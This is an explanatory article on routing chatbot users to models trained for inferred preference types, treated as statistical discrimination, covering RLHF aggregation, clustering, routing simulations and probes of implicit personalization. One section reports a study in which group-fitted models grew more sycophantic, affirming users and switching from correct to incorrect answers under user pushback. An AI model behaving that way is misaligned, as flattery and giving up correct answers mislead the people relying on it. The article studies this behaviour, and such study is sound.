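# Routing users to preference-typed models as statistical discrimination

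## What are preference-typed models and statistical discrimination?

A preference-typed model is a language model that its provider has trained to suit one type of user. Users of the same type want similar things from a model's answers, such as short answers or blunt ones. A provider with several such models needs a router, which selects the model that answers a given user or message. Users rarely state their type, so the router usually has to infer it from what they ask and how they write. It then chooses a model for each user based on what is typical of people who ask and write that way, which economists call statistical discrimination.

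Suppose two people ask a chatbot about chest tightness when they climb stairs. One writes in standard English, the other in the dialect of north-east England. The provider has noticed that people who write in dialect more often pick short, plain answers, so its router sends the dialect writer to a model that learned from people who like brevity. The dialect writer is advised to see a doctor if the tightness lasts. The other user gets the same advice from a different model, along with the signs that call for an ambulance. Neither user learns that there were two models. The provider never asked whether the dialect writer likes short answers, though they may well like them for most questions, perhaps even this one.

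The case is invented, though something like it can happen without a router. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added a new question to each of a set of real conversations between people and chatbots. The right answers did not depend on who was asking, yet the open model Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on a little under half of the medical questions. The conversations differed in subject as well as wording, so style alone may not explain the gap. Other studies of style disagree. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) rewrote 400 Chinese hospital cases in six ways of speaking, including a regional dialect, and found that the way of speaking did not change the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words.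 With preference-typed models, the provider creates such differences on purpose, hoping that each user will like their own version better.

### Fitting a model to people's choices

A language model first learns to predict text, then to imitate good example answers. To bring it closer to what people want, developers commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the method for statisticians. Annotators see a question with two answers and pick the one they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. In one of the survey's examples, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source, and the annotator chose that answer.

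The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and predicts how much people will like the answer as a number, called the reward. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high rewards, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

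$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that an annotator chooses A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50 percent when the rewards are equal, 73 percent when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95 percent when it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

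The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose half the annotators favour long answers by a gap of 2 and the other half favour short ones by the same gap, so each annotator picks the length they favour about 88 percent of the time. These strong opposite tastes cancel out in the pooled choices, and long answers win exactly half of them. The fitted gap is therefore 0, just as it would be if nobody cared about length.

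*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by giving each user type its own reward function. In its example, three equally common types want summaries of different lengths. The first four columns below give their rewards, and the last two are calculated from them. The final column is the chance that a random user prefers the length in that row to one of the other two, picked at random.

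| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average reward but narrowly wins the largest share of choices, because a choice records which answer a person likes better but not by how much. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, ranks answers by the share of choices won, and they extend the argument to RLHF. A single reward therefore averages the votes of people who disagree, which can produce a compromise that hardly anyone likes much.

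Their own remedy keeps one model for everybody and optimizes it for the average reward across types. A developer cannot learn such a model from anonymous choices and needs at least some information about which choices came from the same person. They stay with one model because the system often cannot observe a user's type when the question arrives, and because on matters of truth or safety a common answer may be worth more than one tailored to the user's type. The default model is the single model everyone would get without routing, and any scheme of typed models has to do better than it.

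### Four ways to personalize

A provider that wants to stop averaging its users' preferences can train separate models and use a router to assign each user to one. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, built the first half of such a system. They used 21 annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts to map the annotators' tastes, split them into two clusters, and trained one reward model per cluster. Each reward model could then be used to train its own language model. They argue that a reward model for every individual would be impractical and that one for everybody fits badly, so they use clusters as a compromise. The clusters came from the annotators' choices rather than from types they declared, and what else the members of each cluster have in common is unknown.

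Steering personalises a single model by changing its instructions. The provider adds a few lines about the user, such as "likes short answers, dislikes tables". *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, used steering, with instructions based on summaries of earlier conversations and a questionnaire.

A reward model can also take information about the user as input. In one version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward depends on this information as well as on the features of the answer, so the same answer can score high for one reader and low for another. The information can come from the user's history. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) simulates a platform that estimates a person's tastes from 40 choices between pairs of answers and then uses the estimate to select among answers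 from several models. Such a system does not need types, since each user can have a separate estimate.

The remaining way requires no decision by anybody. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "implicit personalization" for when a model infers a user's background from cues in the prompt and tailors its response accordingly. The shifts that Kearney and colleagues measured look like implicit personalization. *Tailored to you* deliberately excluded it by instructing the model to use what it had about a participant and not to speculate further. Because of implicit personalization, a provider with one model and no router can still end up treating people by type, with less idea of when it is doing so.

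Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, compare a single model for everyone to an off-the-shelf suit and a personalised model to a bespoke suit. By the same analogy, a preference-typed model is a suit in a standard size that the shop assistant picks by looking at the customer. Kirk and colleagues expect profiling and invasions of privacy to be more likely when a system learns traits from implicit cues than when users state what they want.

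Typed models also fit the idea of steerable pluralism, which comes from the debate over whose values AI should follow. In *Position*, a paper on pluralism in AI, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a model steerably pluralistic if its answers faithfully reflect a chosen attribute, such as a value, a perspective or a population. A set of typed models does this as a system, with the router supplying the attribute. The paper warns that broad attributes can stereotype the people they are meant to represent, and typed models carry the same risk.

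### Routing by user and routing by prompt

A router can choose a model without considering the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". That December, the company stopped automatically switching free and low-paying users to the reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Companies often route requests this way to save money. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare now offers a router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router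 costs a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and its success rate is ten points lower.

Routing by user means predicting which answer each person is likely to be happy with. Fradkin and colleagues give the example of someone who usually likes detailed explanations but today asks for a short one. A good router would learn the usual preference from past choices and notice the exception in the prompt, though the researchers estimate that most of the gain comes from knowing the user.

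Routing by prompt and routing by user are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. A router that uses only the prompt still has access to the user's spelling, grammar and vocabulary. If its complexity score were lower for a question in dialect than for the same question in standard English, a cost-saving router would sort users by dialect, even if nobody had planned to route by user.

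### Two kinds of discrimination

Statistical discrimination means treating individuals differently based on beliefs about what is typical of their group, because one lacks better information about them. For example, a car insurer charges a careful 19-year-old more than a careful 45-year-old because teenagers have more accidents on average and the insurer can't tell who is careful. Taste-based discrimination comes from dislike of the group, as when a landlord would rather leave a flat empty for a month than rent it to a tenant with excellent references and a foreign surname. Gary Becker put forward the taste-based account in 1957, and Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the statistical one in the early 1970s.

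The two cases differ in whether better information would change the decision. A device in the car that recorded how the teenager drives could lower the premium, but another glowing reference would not change the landlord's mind. Routing is like the insurer's case. It isn't based on dislike, and a provider that knew exactly what each user wanted would not need the group average. The average can still be inaccurate, and it can harm the people it fits badly.

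User types also differ from demographic groups. A user type is defined by what people want from answers, while a demographic group is defined by traits such as age, sex or ethnicity. Many of these are protected characteristics, so discrimination law restricts treating people differently because of them. Many people who speak in dialect want long answers, for example, but a system that has to guess tastes can easily rely on stereotypes about the demographic group. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of how well models infer unstated preferences from past conversations, found that models were right 48.9 percent of the time when the preference matched a common stereotype and 33.0 percent when it ran against one. Designers sometimes connect group and taste themselves. For *PersonalizedRouter* (2025), a system that chooses among models by user, researchers had a language model write 200 user profiles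 for testing. These profiles tie taste to occupation, so that a student prefers detailed explanations and a visual artist favours vivid imagery.

### Acting on a guess

If types were visible, the case for typed models would be easy to make. In the summary example, each user would get their favourite length and the average reward would be 3, whereas no single length averages more than 1.33. When types are hidden, the router has to guess. Suppose it guesses correctly for three in four users of types A and B, who want opposite things. Their average reward is again 3, compared with 1 if everyone received a medium summary. But one in four gets a reward of 0 and would have been better off with the medium summary. These users have been misrouted, which means they were sent to a model fitted to a type that is not theirs. The average reward can be high even when many users are misrouted.

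OpenAI already runs a system with this structure, although it sorts users by age group and applies protections and feature limits. OpenAI does not mention a separately trained model. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as general conversation topics and the times of day the user is active. It can move an account into the teenagers' version even if the user gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that the system defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure.

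OpenAI concedes that its age prediction is imperfect. When it moves an adult out of the adult version by mistake, it emails them, and they can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. The dialect writer with the tight chest gets no such email, and no document shows how long an answer a person wants. The provider could learn that only by asking the person or watching what they choose over time.

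## How are models for user types built, and how much does a match help?

A provider can also build typed models from records of what people choose over time. The records must link choices made by the same person, but they don't need to include names, ages or stated preferences. The developer looks for groups of people who make similar choices and trains a language model for each group.

### Finding types in people's choices

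Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, do this by clustering. The developer decides on a number of clusters, K, and gives each one a rough reward model to start with. Every person joins the cluster whose reward model makes their recorded choices most probable. The developer then refits each cluster's reward model to the choices of its current members. That changes who fits best where, so some people switch clusters and the reward models need refitting again. The loop ends when hardly anyone moves. It is a search for the K reward models that maximize

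$$\sum_{\text{people } i}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \sum_{\text{choices } j \text{ of } i} \log P_{r_k}(\text{choice } j)$$

Here $P_{r_k}$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of a choice under cluster k's reward model, and taking the maximum over k assigns each person to their best-fitting cluster.

Suppose again that half the users favour long answers and half favour short ones, each by a reward gap of 2. The developer starts by guessing a gap of only 0.5 in each direction. Someone who picked the long answer in four comparisons out of five joins the long-answer cluster. If everyone has made five choices, this first sorting puts almost 99 percent of users in the right cluster. Members of the long-answer cluster pick long answers about 88 percent of the time, so refitting raises the estimated gap from 0.5 to about 2, the true value.

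The method fails with only one choice per person. It puts everyone who picked the long answer in one cluster and everyone who picked the short answer in the other, and it would produce the same two opposed clusters if everyone had tossed a coin. Longer records help, but the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work arguing that either/or choices can mix the tastes of hidden types in ways that no method can separate without further structure. One suggested fix is richer feedback, such as comparisons of three answers.

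The developer also has to choose K, the number of clusters. Park and colleagues prove a bound on how far the finished models fall short of what users want, and the bound shows a trade-off. Adding clusters means that fewer people with different tastes share a model, but each reward model has fewer choices to learn from and becomes less reliable. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) tested the effect of clustering on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. Using a single cluster gave worse results than a finer division, and assigning people to ten clusters at random gave worse results than assigning them by preference.

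Once the clusters stop changing, the developer trains one language model per cluster, using that cluster's reward model. The language models can all share one set of examples. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a similar loop to find clusters of people who want different behaviour from a robot. It then scores one shared pool of recorded robot behaviour with each cluster's reward model, and trains one controller per cluster on the rescored data.

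### Placing users on a scale

A continuous representation gives each user their own position, so it can capture differences between users whom clustering would treat as interchangeable. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as a weighted mix of a few typical tastes. For example, someone's mix might be 70 percent a taste for long summaries and 30 percent a taste for short ones. The system learns the typical tastes from all users' choices, so for a new user it only has to learn the weights, which takes few comparisons.

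Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, using a version of the data in which a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter. For people in the training data, PAL predicted 93 percent of choices correctly, and a rival method with five fixed clusters predicted 91 percent. For new people, PAL reached 92 percent, while the clustering method fell to 55 percent, no better than a method that ignored differences between users. But PAL had seen ten choices from each new person. A clustered system can also use ten choices to assign someone to a cluster, so much of the gap may reflect how the systems handled new people rather than the difference between clusters and scales. The users in the data also disagreed only about length, and their preferences were very clear-cut.

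Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) point out in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a fixed set of reward models gives poor predictions for new users who resemble nobody in the training data, until the developer retrains it. They tried to avoid retraining by having a model infer a person's tastes from a handful of example choices. They proved that a simplified version of the neural network behind language models cannot do this from either/or choices alone, however many it is given. Adding the time people took to choose solved the problem in their theory, because response time carries information about how strong a preference is.

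A provider can estimate tastes on a scale and still keep only a few models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes users by the weight they give to goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Its algorithm builds a small portfolio that contains, for every possible weighting, at least one model close to the best achievable. The provider therefore doesn't have to train, store and run a separate model for each weighting. The guarantee is only that the portfolio contains a suitable model, so a person or system still has to pick the right one for each user.

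### What one model for everyone can achieve

A fair test of typed models needs a good default model to compare them with, and pooled choices do not reliably produce one. Shirali and colleagues prove that when types differ, a single model's goal must be a weighted average of the types' rewards if it is to depend only on what people's choices can reveal. Choices reveal differences in reward but not levels, since adding 10 to all of one type's rewards would not change its choices. A rule such as "do the best for the worst-off type" compares levels across types, so its result can depend on a number that no amount of data would reveal. The plain average counts everybody equally, and Shirali and colleagues adopt it as the natural default, while noting that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

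Standard training on pooled choices instead ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win, which depends on the other answers they were compared with. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common user types.

| Answer | Type A | Type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The second answer has the highest average. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also ranks it highest when the third answer makes up 2 percent of the answers that annotators see, but ranks the first answer highest when the third makes up 4 percent. The first and second answers almost tie against each other, but the first beats the third in 57 percent of their comparisons and the second beats it in only 52 percent, so a few more comparisons with the third answer change the ranking. The annotators' preferences are the same in both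 cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not help. Shirali and colleagues found the same weakness in rewards that they estimated from real opinion surveys. In 306 of 1,519 questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking, and in 136 of them it changed the winner.

Better records help only partly. If the developer knows which pairs of choices came from the same person, it can estimate how much people disagree about an answer and partly correct DPO for that disagreement. If every type labels every comparison, a version of DPO can find the model with the best average reward, but it learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains directly on comparisons, as DPO does, must discard the disagreements to guarantee finding that model. Their practical alternative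 is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and train one language model on the result. A provider that wants a good default model may therefore have to identify its user types anyway.

### What knowing the user is worth

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how much users would gain from being matched to answers they like. They used 128,317 votes on English prompts from 2024 and 2025, covering 105 models. The votes come from Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and vote for one, for a tie, or against both.

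Their choice model gives each answer a utility, which serves as a reward. The utility depends on which model wrote the answer, how accurate another language model judged it to be, and thirteen style features such as length, tables, links, emoji and hedging. Each user has their own weights for these factors, and the prompt can shift them. Differences in utility between answers predict the user's choices, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

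The estimates show that the average user prefers an answer with a table, but that 42 percent of users would rather not have one and 46 percent dislike emoji. Users disagree less about length, and only 9 percent prefer shorter answers. Accuracy matters most overall, but differences in accuracy matter mainly at the low end of the scale. A user with average tastes picks a faultless answer over one scored 7 out of 10 only 57 percent of the time if the answers are otherwise alike.

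These estimates describe how tastes vary across the population, not any particular person's tastes, because Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as if it came from a different user. They assumed that most tastes follow a bell curve and do not depend on what the person asks. Without such assumptions, they could not use anonymous votes to distinguish differences between people from day-to-day changes in how one person votes, and they accept that their estimates may still mix the two.

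They then drew simulated users from these estimates and let various routers choose among ten models' answers to 4,916 real prompts. They compared every router with the default model, meaning the one with the highest average utility of the ten. This was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in mid-2025. The win rate is the predicted chance that a user would prefer the answer the router chose to Gemini's, so 50 percent means the router adds nothing.

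| What the system knows | When it chooses | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | After seeing ten answers | 54% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices | After seeing ten answers | 60% |
| The prompt and the user's exact tastes | After seeing ten answers | 65% |
| The prompt | Before any answer exists | 50% |
| 40 past choices | Before any answer exists | 53% |
| The prompt and 40 past choices | Before any answer exists | 54% |
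| The user's exact tastes | Before any answer exists | 55% |
| The user's exact tastes | No routing; Gemini gets instructions | 68% |

Giving the router the user's tastes raises its win rate from 54 to 65 percent and accounts for 69 percent of the total gain in utility. For 53 percent of the simulated users, the best single model differs from the one with the best average. With this information, the router also picks models that score lower on standard ability tests, averaging 63 points on one index against 70 for Gemini, so a provider that chose its models by test scores alone would miss these gains.

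Much of the improvement, however, can come from a single model. A language model gives a different answer each time it runs, so the researchers also let the router pick among ten answers from Gemini alone. Given the user's exact tastes, the router won 61 percent of the time and gained about two thirds as much utility as it did with ten different models.

### Choosing before any answer exists

The best routers in the table generate ten answers and keep one. A system of typed models normally has to choose a model before generating an answer, because its purpose is to send the user to one model. The prompt alone is then almost useless, with a win rate of 50 percent. If the provider instead uses the user's past choices to assign them one model for everything, the win rate is 51 percent with ten past choices and 53 percent with 40.

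Chance is part of the problem. When models answered the same prompt repeatedly, the utility of a single model's answers varied about as much as one model's advantage over another on that prompt. The forecasts were also weak, and better ones might recover some of the loss. Tastes are easier to act on in advance because they concern habits that a model shows across many prompts, such as writing long answers.

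The 53 percent is the study's closest figure to what simple routing by user achieves, but it probably understates what typed models could do. The ten models were ordinary commercial and open models that their makers had not fitted to these tastes. A model that learned from people who like brevity should suit such users more reliably than a general model that happens to be a bit terse.

For each of 100 simulated users, Fradkin and colleagues turned the user's strongest tastes into up to four plain instructions, such as to keep the answer short or leave out emoji. Gemini with these instructions beat Gemini without them 68 percent of the time. Choosing a model based on the user's tastes and then steering it raised the figure to 72 percent, with only one answer generated per request. Steering is also much cheaper than training a model for each type, so a provider would have to show that typed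 models do better than a few lines of instructions.

The 68 percent applies when the system has exact information about a user's tastes. Instructions based on 40 past choices recovered 63 percent of the gain in utility. Another weakness is that links produced 42 percent of Gemini's gain from steering, and a link raises utility in the choice model whether or not it works. If links had no value to users, steering would win 61 percent of the time and the router with information about the user would win 64 percent.

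Instructions meant for a different user made almost no difference on average. Scored by the wrong user's tastes, a steered answer was worth 0.01 less than an unsteered one on the reward scale, compared with a gain of 1.1 for the right user. The 0.01 is an average over 9,900 mismatched pairs, some with similar tastes and some with opposite ones. In the choice model, an answer full of tables benefits a user who likes tables as much as it annoys one who dislikes them equally strongly, so an average near zero would be expected if such gains and losses cancel. The average therefore doesn't show how much a user with the opposite taste loses, and the level of confidence required before routing a user depends on the size of such losses.

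All of these gains are simulated. No user received a routed answer and voted on it, and the same model described users' tastes and scored the answers. The simulations also assume that a person's tastes stay the same across prompts. If they vary, 40 past choices are less useful than the figures suggest. Arena's visitors are volunteers who may want different things from most people, and the study leaves out cost, delay and how users would feel about being routed. Fradkin and colleagues add that newer models are much better than those in their sample, and they put more weight on the method than on the exact gains.

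### What else changes when a model is fitted to a group

Training a model for a group can change more than the developer intended. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fitted four open models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. These groups are demographic, not user types, but the training resembles that of a typed model. They turned questions from Pew opinion surveys into chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. For each group, they treated the reply that matched its most common survey answer as the preferred one.

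The study compared three methods. The first put a line about the user's group in the prompt, which is a form of steering. The second trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, and the third used DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In total, the study tested 156 combinations of model, group and method, measuring how often each model favoured the group's most common answer on new questions. The results below are for questions on which the groups disagreed.

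| Method | Matches its own group | Matches another group |
|---|---|---|
| No fitting | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| One line in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Imitation | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

DPO adds 11.5 points for people who get their own group's model. People who get another group's model are only about one point worse off than with the unfitted model. This small loss could understate the harm of misrouting, because the measure records only whether the model favours the group's most common answer. It treats a reply that is slightly off the same as one that argues the opposite. It also doesn't measure whether individuals are satisfied, since many members of a group disagree with its most common answer.

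The line in the prompt had very little effect, although steering worked well in the Arena simulations. The instructions in those simulations described what the user wanted, whereas this line gave only the user's group. A model told only that a user has a low income still has to guess what that implies about the user's preferences.

Every group gained from DPO, but not equally. Averaged over the four models, the match with Democrats rose from 40 to 53 percent and the match with Republicans from 35 to 42 percent, which doubled the gap between them. Women gained about three times as much as men, moving from slightly behind them to ahead. The gap between the best-served and worst-served group widened for all five traits, though for education and income the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues do not call the unequal gains unfair, because some groups' answers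 may have been further from the models' original answers.

They also measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. None of the test questions named a group. One test used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided in every case that the poster did. Compared with the unfitted models, three of the four models affirmed the poster more when fitted to Democrats, and all four affirmed the poster less when fitted to Republicans.

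In another test, the model answered a factual question and was then told that the user thought the answer was wrong. Models fitted to Republicans switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one on about 13 percent of the questions, and those fitted to Democrats did so on about 10 percent. The difference was in the same direction in all four models. The training data contained opinions, not facts, so a group's views on social questions somehow affected how often a model kept a correct answer. Each fitted model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance in a particular training run.

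Some of what the tests count as flattery may be opinion. In one post, a man left work for hours to see his grandmother in hospital, then quarrelled with his supervisor over his lunch break. The response from a model fitted to Democrats sided with him against his employer, while the response from the same model fitted to Republicans defended workplace rules. The most similar survey question in the training data asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family, and the two groups had given opposite answers. The first response may therefore reflect a view about work learned from the survey rather than flattery.

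A single sycophancy score would hide most of these changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Models fitted to Democrats affirmed authors more but accepted their version of events less. Zhao and colleagues estimate that between half and seven tenths of the change disappears this way. A provider that fits a model to users who like blunt answers would therefore need to check separately whether the model also abandons correct answers more easily.

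## How does a system guess a user's type from a conversation?

A provider that has trained typed models still has to decide which model each user gets. The table lists the signals a router can use, roughly from most to least direct.

| Signal | Information about taste | Information about identity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated wishes, such as "keep it short" | The most, though a wish may apply only to today's question | Almost none |
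| Past choices between answers | A lot, once there are enough of them | Little, unless tastes differ between groups |
| Topic | Some about content, little about style | Often a lot, as when someone asks about the menopause or school exams |
| Vocabulary and grammar | Some, since a technical term suggests that the user can skip the basics | Region, age, schooling, first language |
| Names and places | Hardly any | Often sex, ethnicity, religion or nationality |
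| Account data, such as hours of use and date of birth | Hardly any, apart from saved settings | Age, location, daily routine |

Signals near the bottom carry less information about taste and more about identity. Someone who signs a message "Agnieszka, Leeds" hasn't indicated whether she likes tables. The router could use her name to predict this only if its records showed that people with Polish names tend to like tables. A user's past choices are much better evidence. In the Arena simulations, 40 choices gave a useful estimate, but a new user hasn't made any yet.

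Signals of a user's identity can also be wrong. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) describe cues that can change a model's answers, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. The playground question could come from a child, a parent or a teacher, and each would want a different answer.

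### How the guess changes with each message

A system can combine these signals using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose there are two user types, people who want short answers and people who want long ones. After a message m, the odds that the user wants short answers are

$$\frac{P(\text{short} \mid m)}{P(\text{long} \mid m)} = \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{short})}{P(m \mid \text{long})}$$

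After each message m, the system multiplies its odds that the user is one type rather than the other by the ratio of how often the two types send a message like m. It then uses the new odds as the starting point for the next message. Before the first message, it starts from the average of whatever group the user seems to belong to.

Suppose the dialect writer with the tight chest wants long answers, but 80 percent of people who write in that dialect want short ones. The odds that the writer wants short answers then start at 4 to 1. Suppose also that people who want long answers ask for more detail in 40 percent of their messages, and people who want short answers do so in 20 percent. Each request for detail halves the odds, and each message without one raises them by a third. The table shows the estimated chance that the writer wants short answers if they ask for more detail in two of every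 five messages.

| Messages so far | Group average of 80% | Group average of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 70% | 37% |
| 10 | 58% | 26% |
| 15 | 45% | 17% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% |

The estimate for the dialect writer takes about 15 messages to fall below half. For someone who sends identical messages but comes from an evenly divided group, it falls below half within five. The two users differ only in their group's average, which can determine which model they get in a short conversation.

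A stated preference changes the estimate much faster. If 30 percent of people who want long answers say so, and 1 percent of everyone else says the same, one such statement lowers the estimated probability that a user doesn't want long answers from 80 percent to 12 percent.

The calculation goes wrong when a system counts the same evidence repeatedly. Dialect that appears in five messages is still one fact about the writer. If people who want short answers are twice as likely as others to write in dialect, seeing it should raise the probability that a user wants short answers from 50 to 67 percent. A system that treats the five messages as independent doubles the odds five times and reaches 97 percent.

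### Finding out by asking

A system can also collect evidence by asking questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models uncover preferences a user has not mentioned. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the user and judged the results.

The simplest task was the game of 20 Questions. The tested model asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions about a secret object and made a guess after each reply. Models given the category, such as fruit or landmarks, found the object in 62 to 95 percent of games. Without the category, most did far worse, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate with fruit fell from 90 to 7 percent. Animals were easier because most models began by asking whether the object was alive, which ruled out many possibilities at once.

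In a more realistic task, the simulated user asked for advice and had one to three preferences, which it revealed only in reply to a question. The model could ask up to ten questions and wrote a new answer after each reply. It succeeded once an answer satisfied every preference. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Topic | One preference | Three preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 93–100% | 87–93% |
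| Personal finance | 80–87% | 70–87% |
| Pet ownership | 80–93% | 67–73% |
| Restaurants while travelling | 77–90% | 20–67% |
| Shopping | 53–73% | 17–50% |

The order of the questions affected how soon a user's preference came up. One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini's questions covered cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, so the user's avoidance of spicy food came up on the third question. Qwen2.5-7B's questions covered Indian regions, local dishes and festivals first, and the preference came up on the fifth.

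The model's most common errors were ignoring a preference it had already found and applying one only in part. The task is much easier when users volunteer information. In a related test on patent summaries, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64 to 100 percent when the simulated user could comment on drafts.

These success rates come from an easier task than routing, because the models had up to ten attempts at an answer, while a router often has to choose a model after one message. The judging was also imperfect. Three newer Claude models checked GPT-4o's work and found, by majority vote, that it had followed its instructions in 74 percent of conversations. The tested models are small and old, so current ones may do considerably better.

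### Reading a model's picture of the user

Researchers can also look for guesses that a model makes without asking the user. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the user, such as their age group, from those numbers. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information.

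Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used probes on three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or social class, and then mentioned six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group. At several points, they added the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for age, gender or social class, and applied the probe to the resulting activations.

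When users had not stated their race, the probe indicated that Gemma classed them as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4 percent of neutral ones. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. Direct questions such as "What is my race?" would not have revealed this, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their replies. Yet when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

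Stating an identity helped, but the probe sometimes still picked a stereotyped group instead. In some conversations, users stated their identity at the start and then brought up topics stereotypical of another group. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma picked the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time and the stated one 24 to 39 percent. The probe on Llama matched the stated identity more often, but still picked the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations. This was an unusually hard test because all six topics pointed to the same group, while a real user's interests are more mixed.

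Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the clash by adjusting the activations towards the stated identity. Afterwards, the model's most likely completion of the added sentence was the stated group in more than 77 percent of conversations. But when users had not stated an identity, adjusting the activations towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions, such as the one about the festival.

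A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about the user, but not that the information affects the answer. Yan and colleagues tested for this effect. They wrote 50 sets of conversations, matched by subject, with versions that contained cues to a race, gender or age group and a neutral version. No version named the group. Each conversation ended with a request for five films, and the researchers compared the recommendations from five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

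The study measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between versions, and what share of the films GPT-4o associated with the group. It also measured how much the cues changed activations in the layers that carried their effect. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white people had no significant effect on any of them.

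Where the cues had a strong effect, larger changes in the activations went with larger changes in the films. The correlation was highest for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B, at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When a conversation contained cues to two traits, such as race and age, the recommendations changed 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the two separate effects.

The researchers then suppressed the part of the activations associated with a trait while the model wrote its answer. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the recommendations 2.5 to 9.2 times as far from the cued ones as an instruction to ignore the trait did. In Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes moved the recommendations toward the cued ones. Even at its strongest setting, the intervention lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

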